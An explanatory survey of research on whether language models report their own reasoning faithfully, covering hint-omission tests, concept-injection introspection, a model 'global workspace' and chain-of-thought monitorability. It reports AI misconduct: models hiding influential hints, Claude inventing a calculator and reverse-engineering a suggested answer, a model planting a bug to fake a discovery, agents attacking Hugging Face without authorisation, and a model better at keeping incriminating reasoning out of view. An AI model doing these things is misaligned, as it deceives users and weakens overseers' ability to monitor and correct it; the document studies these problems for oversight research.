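Neither experiment tested whether a person learned the concept. A word that reliably triggers a behaviour would let researchers produce as many examples as they wanted, vary them and combine them with other requests. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles had only a few fixed examples of each concept. Researchers could give one group of people such a word to experiment with and another group the same number of ready-made examples, then ask both groups to predict which new answers the model would rate highly.

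### Models that teach their users

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose "agentic interpretability", in which a model teaches users to understand it by working out, through conversation, what they know and misunderstand. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It would find out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower plans, introduce a named concept just beyond the player's current ability, and set puzzles suited to the player.

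This would give the grandmasters what they lacked, including explanations in words and answers to their questions. But Kim and colleagues have only proposed it, with hypothetical examples and no results. They say results will be hard to get because each conversation depends on the person's replies, so no two people receive the same explanation, and because a researcher may be unable to check what the model teaches if nobody else knows it.

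*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which people check and correct a model's answers to school mathematics problems. One group sees reasoning written for the user and the other sees ordinary reasoning, and the researchers measure participants' performance as well as their opinions. A similar experiment could test whether the reasoning teaches people an unfamiliar concept, by using problems that require it.

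Kim and colleagues accept that a conversation may leave out important behaviour, and that a deceptive model could mislead its user. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend examining the model's internal activity instead. They also suggest examining it while talking to the model, as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A researcher could replace the Texas features with those for California while the model explained its answer about Dallas. If the answer changed to Sacramento but the explanation still cited Texas, the explanation would be false.

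## Whether models describe their own reasoning truthfully

The simplest way to find out how a language model reached an answer is to ask it. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. They had already traced the calculation with attribution graphs, so they could compare the reply with the model's internal activity.

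In that activity, one path estimates the sum at about 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. But Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

That reply is a good explanation of the result, and a child could use it to add other numbers, but it is a false account of how the model computed the answer. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without any such guidance, so nothing made its explanations match its computation.

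*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three other models, all mid-sized, represent numbers as points on a spiral and add them by a kind of rotation, much like the small network that did clock arithmetic. Describing their method as carrying the 1 would also be false.

The error does no harm here, because people already know how to add. But no person would have described a superhuman system's most valuable methods, so its training text would contain no true account of them to imitate. If it described the nearest human method instead, readers might learn something about the subject but would be wrong about how the system reached its result.

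Models can sometimes describe facts about themselves that they couldn't have copied. In 2025 Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4o to choose between homes, loans and holidays according to randomly generated preferences, such as caring more about quiet surroundings than natural light. The models could then report these preferences fairly accurately. But a new method of calculation may be harder to put into words than a preference for quiet.

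### Hints that models leave out

Claude described its addition after giving the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, so it is more likely to be faithful. When one problem required the square root of 0.64, the traced activity showed Claude working out the square root of 64, as it had written in its chain of thought.

Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude couldn't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. In a second version, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. The actual value, in radians, is about 0.755. When the researchers suggested a different answer, Claude's steps led to that one.

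Tracing every answer this way would take too long, so researchers test faithfulness on a larger scale by planting hints in questions. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, but answers C when told that the user thinks C is right. The hint probably caused the change, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models six kinds of hint, including users' opinions and answers hidden in a question's metadata. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than the others, so lack of space wasn't the reason. When reinforcement learning made a model rely on hints more often, the model still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

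Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. Hints influenced 10,276 of them. In those cases, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint between 39.7% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

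Low rates are therefore not inevitable, but the exact figures depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

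Models can also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for signs of this, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifying each answer differently. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

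Hint tests probably make chains of thought look less useful than they are. A model can follow a hint without working through the problem, so it can leave the hint out of its text and still give the same answer. But if a problem takes hundreds of steps, the model may be unable to solve it without writing many of them down.

### Reasoning that is harder to read

A chain of thought can be readable without being faithful, or the reverse. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers can make a model's text harder to follow, as Kirchner and colleagues found with school mathematics.

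DeepSeek reported a similar problem in January 2025 with R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed several languages. DeepSeek trained the next model, R1, with an added reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

Readable reasoning has already helped investigators. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without authorisation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*).

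OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A more detailed safety document, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI based these findings largely on tests that instructed the model to avoid detection. It found no evidence that Astra concealed reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

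Astra's design also lets it do more of its reasoning without writing anything. An ordinary language model passes its activity through each layer once before producing the next token. Kahn explains that Astra passes it through some layers repeatedly, so steps that might have appeared as text can stay inside the network. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited this technique to keep the reasoning legible. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. OpenAI's overview doesn't give a cause for the decrease, so the design may have contributed little to it.

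### Inserting a concept and asking about it

If more reasoning stays inside the network, people will depend more on models' ability to report activity that never appears in their text. To test those reports, researchers need to know what the activity contains. Lindsey (2026) solved this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by inserting known concepts into the network.

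For one concept, Lindsey recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activity on text in capital letters, subtracted its activity on a comparison text, and added the difference to the model's activity in a new conversation. Lindsey told the model that researchers might have inserted a thought and asked whether it noticed one. The model immediately replied that it did, and connected the thought with loudness or shouting.

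The timing matters because if the model had first written several sentences about shouting, it could have found the answer by reading them. The model also shouldn't be able to answer correctly just by saying a word it is already inclined to say. A model with an inserted concept of love might complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without detecting anything unusual. Asking whether there is an inserted thought is a better test, because the concept of loudness doesn't by itself make the model more likely to answer yes.

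With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and they almost never claimed to detect one that wasn't there. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports similar tests on Google's Gemma 3 27B, and *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on Qwen-32B.

| Model and conditions | Inserted concepts detected | False alarms |
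|---|---|---|
| Gemma, before training as an assistant | About 40% | 42.3% |
| Gemma, after that training | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma, after researchers weakened its tendency to refuse requests | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen, ordinary prompt | 0.3% | Low |
| Qwen, with a document arguing that AI introspection is possible | 39.9% | 0.6 points higher |

Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it reported detecting a concept about as often when researchers had inserted none as when they had inserted one, so its answers didn't show whether a concept was present. After the training, it had some real ability to detect inserted concepts. Researchers traced this ability to two groups of features, one earlier in the network than the other. The later features produce the answer "no" by default. An inserted concept activates the earlier features, which switch off that default.

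A model's denial is weak evidence that it has detected nothing. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found clear signs of detection in Qwen's middle layers even when it answered no. The signs weakened in the last few layers, before they could affect the text.

Models also detect a concept more easily than they name it. When its tendency to refuse was weakened, Gemma detected 63.8% of the concepts but both detected and named only 24.1%. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes two models that often notice an insertion but guess the wrong concept, frequently apples. Neither model gave a false alarm, but with only 30 and 50 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be several per cent.

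Even a correct report can contain invented details. Opus 4.1 described the inserted thought as "overly intense", and Lindsey points out that nobody can verify this.

In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it didn't belong. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also inserted the concept of bread into the model's activity before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its report depended on its earlier activity, as a faithful report should, but was wrong about who had chosen the word.

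### A small workspace that models can report on

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the activity that makes such reports possible. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that most of the brain's processing is unconscious, and that a thought becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that many other processes can use.

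The researchers searched for patterns of activity that could influence what a model might write, either immediately or later. For each layer they calculated

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

where h is the layer's activity at one token and h_final is the last layer's activity at that token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in h changes h_final, and the average covers 1,000 texts. Multiplying a layer's activity by J estimates its usual effect on the last layer. The model's own output step then turns this estimate into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers read the tokens with the highest scores, most of which are words.

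Averaging over many texts keeps the scores from depending too much on any one text. A pattern for spiders might make "eight" more likely in a question about legs, but not in a story about webs. The average keeps mainly the words that the pattern makes more likely in general, such as "spider".

The researchers gave a model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The high-scoring words included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, replacing the unspoken middle step produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

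They then tested whether these patterns also control what a model reports. They divided the activity for each concept into a workspace part, which accounted for only 6–7% of its variation, and the rest. In one task, the model had to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. When they replaced the workspace part with another item's, that item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest.

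The workspace typically has about 25 word patterns active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. Several patterns may represent a single idea, so the workspace holds even fewer separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present in the workspace at any point.

Most of what the model does happens outside the workspace. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace. The model then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The paper also reports that removing the workspace's most active contents left a model able to write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions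 about as well as before, while its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

This may explain the false account of 36 + 59. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the workspace contained 21, then 42, then 49. These are the results of the steps, but they don't show how the network got from 4 and 17 to 21. If that part happens outside the workspace, the model can't report it, and its account has to come from explanations in its training text. Similarly, people can recognise a face but have to guess which features they used.

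Removing the workspace's contents harmed performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its steps. The text could hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in the workspace. This is good evidence that a chain of thought can help a model reach its answer. It also helps explain the concern about designs like Astra's, which may let a model do more before it has to write anything down.

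The workspace can reveal things a model leaves out of its text. In one test before the release of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some code, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The word "fake" appeared in the workspace before the model had written anything suggesting deception.

The method finds only concepts that match a single token, although Gurnee and colleagues have extended it to some longer words and phrases. They acknowledge that it captures only part of the workspace. A concept with no word for it might appear as several loosely related words or not at all, so the method is likely to work worst on the new concepts that people would most need a superhuman system to explain. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but the main experiments used Anthropic's own models.

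### Translating internal activity into sentences

People still have to work out what a list of words such as "fake" and "panic" means. Some researchers instead train a model to describe another model's activity in sentences. In 2024 Alexander Pan and colleagues gave a model instructions, such as adopting a persona, and recorded its activity as it handled an ordinary request. They trained a second model to answer questions about the instructions using only the recorded activity.

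In 2025 Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained translators of this kind on a wider range of tasks. These could identify facts and harmful tendencies that another model had acquired in training, even when the text that model was processing contained no sign of them.

Researchers usually check a translation against something they already know, such as the instructions they gave. They could also change the activity and see whether the translation changes to match, or give the translation to another model and measure how accurately it can rebuild the original activity.

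Common tests of whether a model can translate internal activity into words can be too easy. In 2025, Millicent Li and colleagues found that a model could pass them without access to any internal activity, because the text alone contained enough information. In controlled experiments, the translations often reflected what the translator had learned in its own training. For example, if a model wrongly computes that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Houston, a translator that learned the correct answer in training might report that the model had computed Austin.

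Rebuilding the activity isn't a perfect check either. A model's activity depends heavily on the text it is reading, so another model might be able to rebuild much of the activity from a translation that only repeated that text.

A translator could also fail like the reporter in the diamond vault example, by learning to give descriptions that people would believe instead of accurate ones.

### When nobody knows what the answer should be

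In most of these tests, researchers know what a faithful report would contain because they planted the hint or inserted the concept. When the model's answer changed from 8 legs to 6, they could tell that the model had used the new concept correctly because they knew ants have six legs.

Suppose a superhuman system recommends a drug and gives an interaction between two proteins as its reason. Researchers could remove the concept of that interaction from the system's activity and see whether the recommendation changed. If it did, the concept probably mattered. But because they wouldn't know what the system should recommend without the concept, they couldn't easily tell whether it had played the part the system described or whether removing it had just disrupted the reasoning. Removing unrelated concepts for comparison would help, but it wouldn't show that the rest of the explanation was true.

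Developers could train models to describe their methods accurately in cases where researchers have traced those methods. A model trained this way might correctly describe how it adds numbers but still give a conventional human explanation for a method nobody had traced. Researchers could test for this by training a model to do an invented calculation that no human text describes, so that it has no ready-made explanation to repeat. They would then trace the method it developed and ask it how it reached its answers.

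A faithful report can also describe faulty reasoning, so it doesn't establish that the answer is right. Claude's claim that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 is false, but it is as good as a true account for someone who only wants to know whether the sum is 95, because carrying the 1 proves the answer. Faithfulness matters most when people can't check a result independently and have to judge it by how the system reached it.
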